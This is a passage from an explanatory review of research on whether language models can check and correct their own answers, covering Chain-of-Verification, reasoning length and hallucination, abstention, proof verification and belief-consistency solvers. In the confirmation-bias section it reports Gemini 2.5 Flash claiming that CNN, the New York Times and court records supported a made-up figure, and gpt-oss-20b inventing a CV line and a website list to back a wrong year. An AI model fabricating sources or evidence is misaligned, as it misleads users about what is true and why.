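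A comparison with random guessing shows how weak that evidence is. A program could take GPT-3.5's first answers and pick an untried option at random whenever the stopping signal showed an error. Because CommonsenseQA questions have five options, it would fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the remainder in the second, bringing accuracy to 87.9%. GPT-3.5's reviews beat this by less than 2 points. GPT-4's reviews reached 85.5%, while random guessing would have reached 91%.

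Huang and colleagues found two other ways a study can overstate the benefit of a review. One is to ignore how many responses the review uses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds of debate, up from 76.7% for a single answer. But the debate used nine responses, and a simple vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

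The other is to put instructions in the review prompt that belonged in the original question. In one earlier study, a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, and reviews helped it include more of them. The first prompt had no clear instruction to include them all. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction to the first prompt, the model included 81.8% of the words without any review, more than the earlier study had achieved with one. A review then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

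### Finding an error and fixing it

A failed revision doesn't show whether the model missed the error or found it but couldn't fix it. Tyen and colleagues (2023) tested finding and fixing errors separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They built BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of chains of thought with the first wrong step labeled. The tasks include sorting words, doing multi-step arithmetic and tracking objects as people swap them.

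The models that Tyen and colleagues tested were generally poor at finding the mistake. When given its location, however, the models could correct their output well enough to raise accuracy. The researchers concluded that finding mistakes was an important bottleneck. They trained a small classifier that found mistakes more accurately, but not accurately enough to make the corrections worthwhile.

Giving a model the location of an error helps it a lot, because this reveals both that there is something to fix and where to look. Revealing that there is an error protects right answers much as a stopping signal does. Tyen and colleagues also tested correction only on a deliberately skewed sample of chains, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to an ordinary mix of right and wrong answers.

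In 2023, conventional models did badly on all five tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) ran the benchmark on reasoning models and found that they showed an emerging ability to identify their own errors. The 2023 results are therefore not a fixed limit on what language models can do.

### Reflection on open-ended tasks

Most of these tasks have one right answer. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) uses a task with many acceptable answers and strict rules. Eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. People tend to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.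 Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing test question.

Each model wrote four questions at a time, and three AI judges marked them. The model then explained what was wrong with the failed questions, wrote itself advice and tried again. The share of acceptable questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

Most of this apparently large improvement could have come from simply trying again. The models retried only the questions whose answers the judges had rejected, so a retry could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The figures imply that about 27% of the retries succeeded, compared with 23% of first attempts. Retrying without advice worked about as well as retrying with two of the three kinds of written advice. Asking for an explanation of the failure worked slightly better.

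The overall figure also combines two versions of the task that had different results. When the models had to invent questions, about 13% of retries succeeded, compared with 17% of first attempts. When they could adapt existing trick questions, 44% of retries succeeded, compared with 29% of first attempts. Reflection, or at least a second attempt after feedback, may have helped in the second version.

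When a retry failed, it broke the same type of rule as before 85% of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that chance alone would give about 75%, because a few types of failure were very common. In their most striking example, OpenAI's o4-mini submitted a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day, then submitted it again after reflecting on the failure. The model had correctly stated the rule against copying from the original test, but it had wrongly reasoned that the riddle wasn't in that test.

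The study's AI judges agreed only moderately with human markers, so some of the pass and fail marks are probably wrong. Its models also date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since.

### When author and judge agree

A review is hard to interpret if the model uses one standard when it writes and another when it judges. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models for this inconsistency, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each test, a model produced something with a specified property and then judged whether its output had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question to make "none of the above" the correct answer, and then tried to answer the new question.

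Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 on that test, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most models were far more consistent on simpler tasks, such as giving an example of a concept and later confirming that it was one.

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether models that agree with themselves are more reliable, using a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models with higher agreement reproduced more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on ordinary medical questions. The estimated odds of reproducing a mistake were about 12% higher for each 0.1 increase in agreement score.

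That result rests on a comparison of only ten models. The analysis has 440 combinations of model and medical concept, but within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes on it. The link also weakened substantially without the test that measures whether a model will write and then approve a correct answer with an incomplete explanation.

That test suggests that the result may simply reflect models approving whatever they have written, which can earn a good score in many of the tests. A model with this habit would also approve its own mistakes, much as GPT-3.5 approved almost every chain that Ling and colleagues showed it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure doesn't yet separate this bias from a consistent use of concepts. Either way, a model's approval of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

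### Rejecting a solution if any check finds an error

If a verifier approves too readily, its rare objections deserve more weight than its approvals. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by having a model check a proof several times and rejecting the proof if any check finds an error.

An example with invented numbers shows why rejecting a proof on a single objection can work better than a majority vote. Suppose one check catches a subtle error 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound proof 2% of the time. If five checks make independent mistakes, a majority of them will catch the error only about 16% of the time, less often than a single check. If one objection is enough, the five checks will catch it 83% of the time and wrongly reject about 10% of sound proofs. This gain depends on the mistakes being independent.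 If the model misreads the problem in the same way every time, five checks will be no better than one.

The most efficient version of the method starts with a check of the whole proof. If the proof passes, the model checks each half closely, then each quarter, and it stops as soon as it finds an error. It therefore finds obvious errors with little computation and does the detailed checks only on proofs that passed the earlier ones.

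Huang, Tang and colleagues tried this on 300 expert-graded proofs for olympiad-level problems. With a single check, GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the correct proofs and caught about 68% of the faulty ones. With up to seven checks, it accepted 86% and caught 84%. Majority voting made almost no difference, however many checks they ran.

The stricter rule catches more errors but is less selective. On these figures, a single check flags faulty proofs at almost 9 times the rate of correct ones, compared with about 6 times for the repeated checks. If every flag led to a revision, the stricter rule would be a poor choice for a model that is nearly always right. It makes more sense on very hard problems, where most first attempts contain errors.

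Some of the apparent false alarms were real errors. The researchers reread proofs that experts had marked as correct but the repeated checks had rejected. In 8 of 10 such cases from Gemini 3 Pro, the model had found a critical error that the experts had missed. GPT-5 had found critical errors in 9 of 20 cases and minor errors in another 9. The much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B had found a critical error in 1 of 20 cases, and 18 of its objections were nonsense. Benchmarks with faulty labels will therefore underrate strong verifiers, but not weak ones.

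Gemini 3 Pro then wrote proofs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised each one until it passed the checks. It scored 13 out of 42 without any checking, 17 with twelve identical checks per round, and 22 with the version that divides proofs into parts. The improvement contrasts with the 2023 results, since the model had no access to the correct answers while it worked.

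The experiment was small, though, with one graded set of proofs per method. The gains were also uneven. The score rose from 0 to 7 out of 7 on one problem and fell from 6 to 4 on another. The best method used nearly eight times as much computation as a single attempt, and the experiment didn't test using the same amount on fresh attempts. It also doesn't show why revision helped here when it had failed on GSM8K. Gemini 3 Pro is a much stronger checker than GPT-4 was, but it also started with a low score, which left more proofs to fix and fewer good ones to spoil.

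Methods for choosing among candidates have also improved. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model grades two attempts at a task on a 20-point scale. The method averages all 20 grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, whereas an ordinary AI judge reports only its most likely grade. This produces fewer ties. The method was tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The share of pairs in which the verifier preferred the successful attempt rose from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating the grading 16 times gave a smaller gain, from 74.7% to 77.4%. Averaging grades for three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone.

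The method solved 86.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks when it was used to choose the final attempt. When Kwok and colleagues pooled attempts from the whole public leaderboard, at least one attempt succeeded on 98.9% of tasks. The two figures may not come from the same pool of attempts, so the gap between them only roughly indicates how much a perfect verifier would add. But it suggests that failures on these tasks now happen more often because nothing reliably picks out a right answer than because models can't produce one.

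## Review prompts and longer thinking on facts that must be remembered

On closed-book questions, the model has to recall facts better during a review than it did in its first answer. Researchers have tried to improve recall by having the model question its claims one at a time and by giving it longer to think before it answers.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, report the strongest evidence that checking can improve remembered facts. Their method has four steps, and the same model carries out all of them:

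1. It drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the draft's claims.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer that takes any conflicts into account.

In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York. The draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then writes a question about where each of them was born and answers Chicago, Queens and Boston. The final list drops Clinton and Bloomberg, keeps Trump and adds Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The model could state the birthplaces, but it hadn't used them when it wrote the draft.

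The versions of the method differ mainly in what text the model is given at the third step. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers them in one request that includes the draft. This is risky because language models tend to repeat text from their input. If the draft lists Bloomberg among people born in New York, "New York" becomes a more likely answer to the question about his birthplace, and the check can repeat the error it should catch. The two-step version answers the questions in a new request that leaves out the draft. The factored version answers each question in its own request, so the answers can't influence each other either.

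Factor-and-revise adds one more request per question, in which the model compares its answer with the draft and states whether they conflict. In the paper's example, the draft mentions the 1845 US annexation of Texas. The model asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, answers 1836, and is then supposed to detect an inconsistency. But both dates are right, because Texas was independent for the nine years in between, so the cross-check would raise a false alarm.

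Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on three main kinds of task. Wikidata questions ask for lists, such as politicians born in Boston. The answers are scored by precision, the share of listed names that are right. MultiSpanQA questions have several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when. These answers are scored by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of the correct answers that the model gave. For biographies, a program used documents to estimate the share of stated facts that were true.

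| Version | Wikidata precision | Right names per list | Wrong names per list | MultiSpanQA F1 | Biography facts judged true | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 17% | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.39 | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 29% | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 | – | – | – |
| Factored | 32% | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factor-and-revise | – | – | – | – | 71.4% | 12.3 |

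Every row uses Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, with worked examples in the prompt. The paper also lists much lower scores for Llama 2 70B Chat, but using that different model as the baseline would exaggerate the gain. Hiding the draft worked better than the joint version on every task. On a harder set of list questions built from Wikipedia categories, precision rose from 12% to 15% with the joint version and to 22% with the factored version.

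### How much of the gain comes from deleting claims

Much of the improvement on lists comes from shortening them. The two-step version cut the average Wikidata list from about 3.5 names to 1.1. The number of wrong names fell by 77%, but the number of correct ones also fell by 36%. Deleting names at random would have left precision at 17%, and the check raised it above that, so it did tell true claims from false ones.

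Biographies show a similar pattern, with a smaller loss of true facts. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly 9.3 true and 7.3 false facts per biography without a check, and 8.8 true and 3.5 false with factor-and-revise. The check halved the false facts, but each biography also lost about half a true fact on average.

MultiSpanQA is the exception. With the factored version, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting answers can't raise recall, so the model must have produced correct answers that its drafts had missed. However, the checked version used several requests to the baseline's one, and the paper doesn't report what a second independent draft would have achieved.

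These gains don't require new information, because a first draft may not use everything the model has stored. About 17% of the names in Llama's unchecked lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

One likely reason is the direction of the question. "Name politicians born in Boston" goes from a city to people, while "Where was this politician born?" goes from a person to a city. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could directly recall 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question ran in the same direction as the source text, and 74% when it ran the other way. The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form. The models could often recognise an answer they couldn't produce, and a checking question makes use of this ability.

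That explanation doesn't fit biographies, where the draft and the check are about the same person. Asking about one fact at a time may help there because it removes the surrounding text that pushes the model towards a plausible continuation. A bare question like Ada's birth year has no easier direction to ask in and no surrounding text to remove, so the method should help much less.

The wording of the checking questions also matters. On the Wikipedia-category lists, open questions gave 22% precision, yes-or-no questions that the model wrote gave 19%, and yes-or-no questions from a fixed template gave 16%. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained, so "When was Ada born?" is a better check than "Was Ada born in 2000?"

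Results on later models are less encouraging. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compares separate checking questions with a plain review prompt across eight models and six datasets. The questions caught 59% of errors and the plain prompt caught 55%, with the same rate of false alarms.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B on chemistry facts, including molecular formulas and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). Simply asking for self-critique raised the error rate for formation energies from 31% to 38%, because it corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification, which used four requests per question, did not reduce errors on any type of fact. This may be because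 there is no easier way to ask for a formation energy, and a model that never learned a compound's value can't recall it on a second try.

### Thinking for longer

Reasoning models can review their own claims without a special prompt, by writing a longer chain of thought. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this helps 14 such models answer closed-book questions from three benchmarks. SimpleQA questions are each about a single fact, often an obscure one. FACTS Parametric has questions like those people type into a search engine, and FRAMES has questions that require several facts, such as "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?"

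The researchers varied how long each model thought by changing its effort setting or token budget. For open models with neither, they added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times. They told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". They left that instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because, with it, both declined to answer more than 80% of the questions.

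Longer thinking mostly left accuracy unchanged. o4-mini's reasoning tokens increased more than eightfold, with almost no change in its score on any benchmark. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high effort. The main exceptions were the two Gemini 2.5 models, which gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as their budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smallest budgets had cut them off before they finished.

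Hallucinations, which Zhao and colleagues measured as the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, often rose with longer thinking. On SimpleQA, that share rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini as its average chain grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. It rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. Hallucinations clearly fell in only a few cases, including Grok-3 mini (4.4 points) and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (more than 12 points).

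Those models date from 2025. There is some evidence that longer thinking makes little difference in newer models too, but it comes from a task that doesn't test recall of real-world facts from training. *HalluWorld* (2026) asks models about a simulated grid world. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of questions both with reasoning off and at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate went from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% with the most thinking.

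### Some thinking compared with none

Flat accuracy at longer lengths doesn't mean that thinking is useless for recall. Zhao and colleagues point out that some thinking often beats none, and their comparison on SimpleQA shows how differently models respond. The last two columns follow from the published figures:

| Model | Thinking | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
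| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | Low effort | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256-token budget | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 10% |

GPT-5 doubled its correct answers and made fewer mistakes, using under 500 reasoning tokens on average. This looks like real recall of stored facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly attempted more questions, and its success rate stayed about the same.

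Thinking also helped recall in other experiments. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared GPT-OSS-20B with and without reasoning on the trivia questions in TriviaQA. Reasoning raised its score from 45.2% to 60.1%. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised it another 1.1 points, and raised the score of the much stronger GPT-5.2 from 90.8% to 91.5%. The phrase didn't help the open models on mathematics. Ma and Hewitt infer that training on mathematics and code had not taught the models to reason as well as they could when recalling facts.

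Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. Calderon and colleagues found that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for those from little-read Wikipedia pages, compared with 11.3 points for those from popular ones.

Part of the benefit comes from extra computation, since even meaningless filler helps. Gekhman and colleagues found that the content of the chain matters too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers then took the facts from that chain, removed the one that stated the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. It still answered correctly, but not when given filler of the same length instead. The related facts had made the missing one easier to recall.

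Related facts help less when they are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the chains. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, 41.4% of chains with only true facts reached the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those containing a false one. On simpler questions about named entities, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains for the same question and still found a gap.

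A model can reach a correct answer while stating false facts in its reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) sampled chains of thought that reached correct answers on two question sets. In the worst model's chains, 55% of the sentences were hallucinated.

### Declining more or fewer questions

Qwen3-8B shows how abstention can look like better factual knowledge. With thinking on, it declined to answer two-thirds of the questions, up from a fifth. Its hallucination rate fell by 47 points and its accuracy on the questions it answered doubled, but it got slightly fewer questions right overall.

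Changes in whether a model answers or declines also explain most of the differences at longer thinking lengths. Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same questions at lower and higher effort settings. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new hallucinations came from questions it had declined at low effort. On the other two benchmarks, the figure was above 85%. Grok-3 mini hallucinated less at higher effort, but on SimpleQA 93.1% of the hallucinations it avoided became abstentions and only 6.9% became correct answers.

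The 95.0% figure counts only failed attempts, so it can't show on its own whether the extra attempts were worthwhile. The flat accuracy shows that they weren't, because accuracy would have risen if many of them had succeeded.

Inviting the model to abstain didn't cause the flat accuracy either. When Zhao and colleagues removed the invitation from the prompt for several models, longer thinking still brought no consistent gain in accuracy. Hallucinations became much more common, with rates above 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and above 90% for Qwen3-8B.

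Thinking probably encourages guessing more on some questions than on others. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models where they lack knowledge, also finds more hallucination in reasoning models than in others. But in that test gpt-oss-20b, the model with the 25-point rise on SimpleQA, hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort. This comparison is less certain because the model's longer chains often ran past the token limit.

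A model's tendency to answer can also change while its knowledge stays the same. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a reasoning model on a single unanswerable question, with no label, to behave as it would if the prompt had told it to abstain when appropriate. Afterwards, the model abstained far more readily on unanswerable questions. Its ability to detect the faulty premises hadn't changed, but it had stopped answering in spite of detecting them.

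Abstaining can be the right choice, but a fair test has to count the good answers lost when a model abstains. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) counted these losses in *Do I Really Know?*. Their method trains a model to draft an answer, ask itself a checking question, answer the original question again and decline if the second answer disagrees with the draft. As in factored Chain-of-Verification, the answers to the checking questions in the training examples were written without access to the draft.

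On TriviaQA, one version of the training cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 10.0% of all questions, while right answers fell from 77.0% to 74.7%. The trained model declined some questions it had previously answered correctly, which made up 4.5% of the total. That alone would have reduced right answers to 72.5%, so answers to at least 2.2% of questions must have been newly correct. Most of the benefit still came from withholding wrong answers. A cruder method, which trained the model to refuse questions it had previously got wrong, cut wrong answers to 6.9% but also reduced right answers to 64.3%.

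### Confirmation bias in the chains

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief. Zhao and colleagues found signs of it when they read reasoning chains from gpt-oss-20b. One question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low reasoning effort, the model considered several years between 2009 and 2014 and then declined to answer.

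The right answer is 1993, but at high effort the model first suggested 2008, then 2004, then "maybe in 2005". It then recalled a line on Mylopoulos's CV and a list on the society's website, both giving 2005, and wrote that it was "fairly sure". The chain also states twice that the society named its first Fellows in 2001. This claim can't be true if Mylopoulos became a Fellow in 1993, but it made the correct year look impossible.

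Most of the details in that chain support one another, as the steps of Chain B do in the Ada example. A check for contradictions would probably accept the final answer, since the model made up evidence to fit it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar with a question about a bail bond. With a budget of 256 tokens, it reached the limit and declined to answer. With 512, it answered $2 million and claimed that CNN, the *New York Times* and court documents all gave that figure. The bond was $3,000, and the model had no access to any of those sources.

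Zhao and colleagues also found where the wrong final answer first appeared in each chain. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. They interpret this as the model settling on an answer earlier and then defending it. However, the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens in them than in the low-effort chains. The model did write a lot of text after first mentioning its wrong answer, and the answer kept reappearing in that text.

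The evidence comes from one fairly small model and a handful of published chains, and it doesn't prove that the fabricated details caused the errors. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes between a prior belief affecting which reasoning steps the model writes and affecting which answer it draws from them. If the belief mainly affects how the model draws its answer, the written steps may have little influence.

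Thinking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes TriviaQA questions that a model answers correctly without thinking but incorrectly with it. The paper suggests that the model often has the correct fact, but longer thinking makes it confuse similar people or places, or elaborate on unsupported links.

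More thinking doesn't always strengthen confirmation bias. *DERELAB* (2026) measures whether models update a conclusion when given new evidence that conflicts with it. Nearly every model showed a bias towards its earlier conclusion, but Qwen3-32B showed almost none with extended thinking. That test provides the evidence in the prompt, whereas a model answering a closed-book question has to recall its own evidence, and its errors can shape what it recalls.

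### Checking with search or a database

Extra thinking helped GPT-5 mini answer hard factual questions only when it could search for documents. Zhao and colleagues gave the model 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set that requires combining several hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut hallucinations from 16.6% to 8.0%. The model also declined slightly fewer questions, so abstention doesn't explain the drop in hallucinations. Without search, it wrote nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy didn't change and its hallucination rate rose by more than 10 percentage points.

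The improvement with search may come partly from running more searches and partly from making better use of the results. Either way, the model had new evidence to think about. *FineVerify* (2026), a follow-up method from the same group, tells the verifier to judge each statement only by the retrieved documents, not by the model's own memory.

Search can also help choose among chains. In a simulation, Gekhman and colleagues kept only chains that recalled at least one fact and contained no false ones, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the cleaned-up SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3%. Preferring chains that recalled any facts gave 30.2%, so about two-thirds of the gain required no outside information.

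Polat and colleagues used databases to correct individual claims. Their program extracts each formula or measurement from a model's response and looks it up. If it doesn't match the database, the program gives the model the reference value and asks for that claim again. Across the four models, this cut the error rate for the molecular formulas they gave from 22% to 4%. The formula for when revision helps gives nearly the same result. The check caught 82% of the wrong molecular formulas and the model corrected 97% of those, so the predicted error rate is 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or about 4.5%.

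The stronger models had less room to improve. Qwen3-235B's error rate on formulas fell from 46% to 1%, while GPT-5.5's was 1% to begin with. On formation energies, the program caught only 19% of the errors, and the overall error rate fell from 31% to 24%.

Finding more errors didn't help unless the check also supplied the right value. Polat and colleagues added a second detector that flagged a claim when the model's repeated answers disagreed. This raised the share of formation-energy errors caught to about 94% but didn't improve accuracy. The detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, and across the models, only 46% of flagged answers were correct when the model tried again.

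Outside sources can be incomplete. When the researchers replaced their prepared reference data with live lookups, the lookups covered only about a fifth of the crystal structures and formation energies. The models then declined to answer more than half of those questions.

A reference can also disagree with a correct answer. The program flagged 116 answers for band gap, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity, but 107 of them were correct. The models had given experimental values, while the database held values from a calculation known to underestimate band gaps. Revising those answers to match the database would have made them wrong, so the researchers changed the marking to accept either kind of value.

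## Experiments that score consistency and accuracy separately

Most of the experiments so far scored only final answers, so if a check left accuracy unchanged, they can't show whether it made the reasoning more consistent. A few studies score both consistency and accuracy, before and after the same intervention. Their results depend heavily on where the check's rules and premises come from.

### Removing contradictions from a model's beliefs

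In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) built REFLEX, a system that looks for contradictions among hundreds of related statements, not just within one chain. They count a statement as a belief of the model if the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true. One of their questions is which animal gives live birth, a giraffe or a spider. When asked about each animal separately, the model answered "yes" both times, with more confidence for the spider.

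REFLEX builds a belief graph, with rules linking the statements, in four steps:

1. It turns each answer option into a statement, such as "giraffes give live birth".
2. It asks the model for premises that would together imply the statement. For the giraffe, the model produced "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal".
3. It asks the model whether each premise is true and whether the premises really imply the statement, and records how confident each reply is.
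4. It does the same for the premises themselves and for the negation of each statement, down to a fixed depth.

REFLEX also adds two standing rules: a statement and its negation can't both be true, and only one answer option should be right. The graph for an average question has more than 350 nodes. A solver then looks for the way to settle the contradictions that has the lowest total penalty. The penalty for changing a belief is the model's confidence in it, and the penalty for leaving a rule broken is the confidence attached to that rule.

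In the giraffe example, the model accepted both "spiders give live birth" and "spiders don't give live birth". Suppose its confidence is 0.9 in the first statement, 0.7 in the second and 0.8 in "giraffes give live birth", and that each broken rule costs 1. These numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the rest of the graph:

| Change | Cost of changed beliefs | Rules still broken | Total cost |
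|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Reject "spiders give live birth" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reject "spiders don't give live birth" | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Reject "giraffes give live birth" | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 |

Rejecting "spiders give live birth" carries the lowest total penalty, even though the model is more confident in that statement than in either of the other two. That belief breaks two rules, while two premises about mammals support the belief about giraffes. The answer changes from the spider to the giraffe, which is correct.

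Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using an 11-billion-parameter model that they left unchanged. To measure consistency, they took the rules whose premises the model labeled true and counted how often it also labeled the conclusion true.

| Question set | Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
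| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points. Accuracy hardly moved, with a net gain of about 5 right answers out of 1,623.

The rise in consistency is almost automatic, because the solver minimises the penalty for broken rules and the consistency score counts broken rules, so the accuracy columns are more informative. Kassner and colleagues regard stable accuracy as a success, since their aim was to give each answer a set of reasons that a user can inspect. But removing most of the contradictions fixed only a handful of wrong answers, which suggests that contradictions are not a good guide to which answers are wrong.

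One reason it didn't is that most of the graph doesn't directly affect accuracy. The solver can repair dozens of beliefs about mammals and rodents without changing which option it selects. The consistency score includes all of those repairs, while accuracy depends only on the one option selected for each question.

A repair that does change the answer can make it worse. One question was which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, and the right answer was mountain glaciers. The model had correctly rejected river deltas. But it also strongly believed two false statements, that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water, which together imply that deltas qualify. The solver removed the contradiction by changing the one correct belief, which produced a small network with the same fault as Chain B.

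Kassner and colleagues examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, false beliefs survived because the model was confident in them or had little evidence against them. In another 30% or so, the graph lacked a necessary rule. For example, one question was which loss a human can't survive. The graph didn't include the fact that people can live with one lung, so the solver couldn't find a contradiction, and REFLEX chose a lung over the liver.

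### When the rules come from outside the model

Two earlier systems used similar solvers and reported much larger gains in accuracy. The first, *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), asked a smaller model yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants. Its 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "nothing is both a bird and a fish", came from people and public databases, not from the model.

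They also tried a gentler method, which puts some of the model's earlier answers into the prompt. The model wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, for instance, but it got this right when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Accuracy here is an F1 score:

| Method | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| Random earlier answers about the same animal or plant in the prompt | 77.8 | 72.3% |
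| Most relevant earlier answers in the prompt | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| Solver with outside rules | 85.8 | 96.0% |

Combining the solver with relevant reminders raised F1 slightly further, to 86.6. Either score can change without the other. The second row is the most surprising, because accuracy rose by more than 8 points while consistency stayed the same.

The solver's 16-point gain is due largely to the model's tendency to accept false statements. The model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. When a model accepts far too many statements, rules about which ones can't be true together will mostly remove false ones. For example, the model accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with "a pine is a tree" and other accepted statements, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

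The rules also contain information about the world that the model may lack, so the limit on rereading doesn't apply to this system. The test favours the solver, because people labelled only some of the facts by hand, and Kassner and colleagues used the same rules to derive the rest. The answer key therefore largely agrees with the rules.

Even so, the solver sometimes replaced a true belief with a false one. In one case, the model correctly believed that a rat is not a cat, but it also believed that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules linked those features to cats and together outweighed a strong rule that implied the opposite, so the solver concluded that a rat is a cat.

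The second system, ConCoRD, replaces handwritten rules with a separate model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. Their example is a model whose top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The judging model detects a conflict, and the solver switches the answer for Afghanistan to the next candidate, Kabul.

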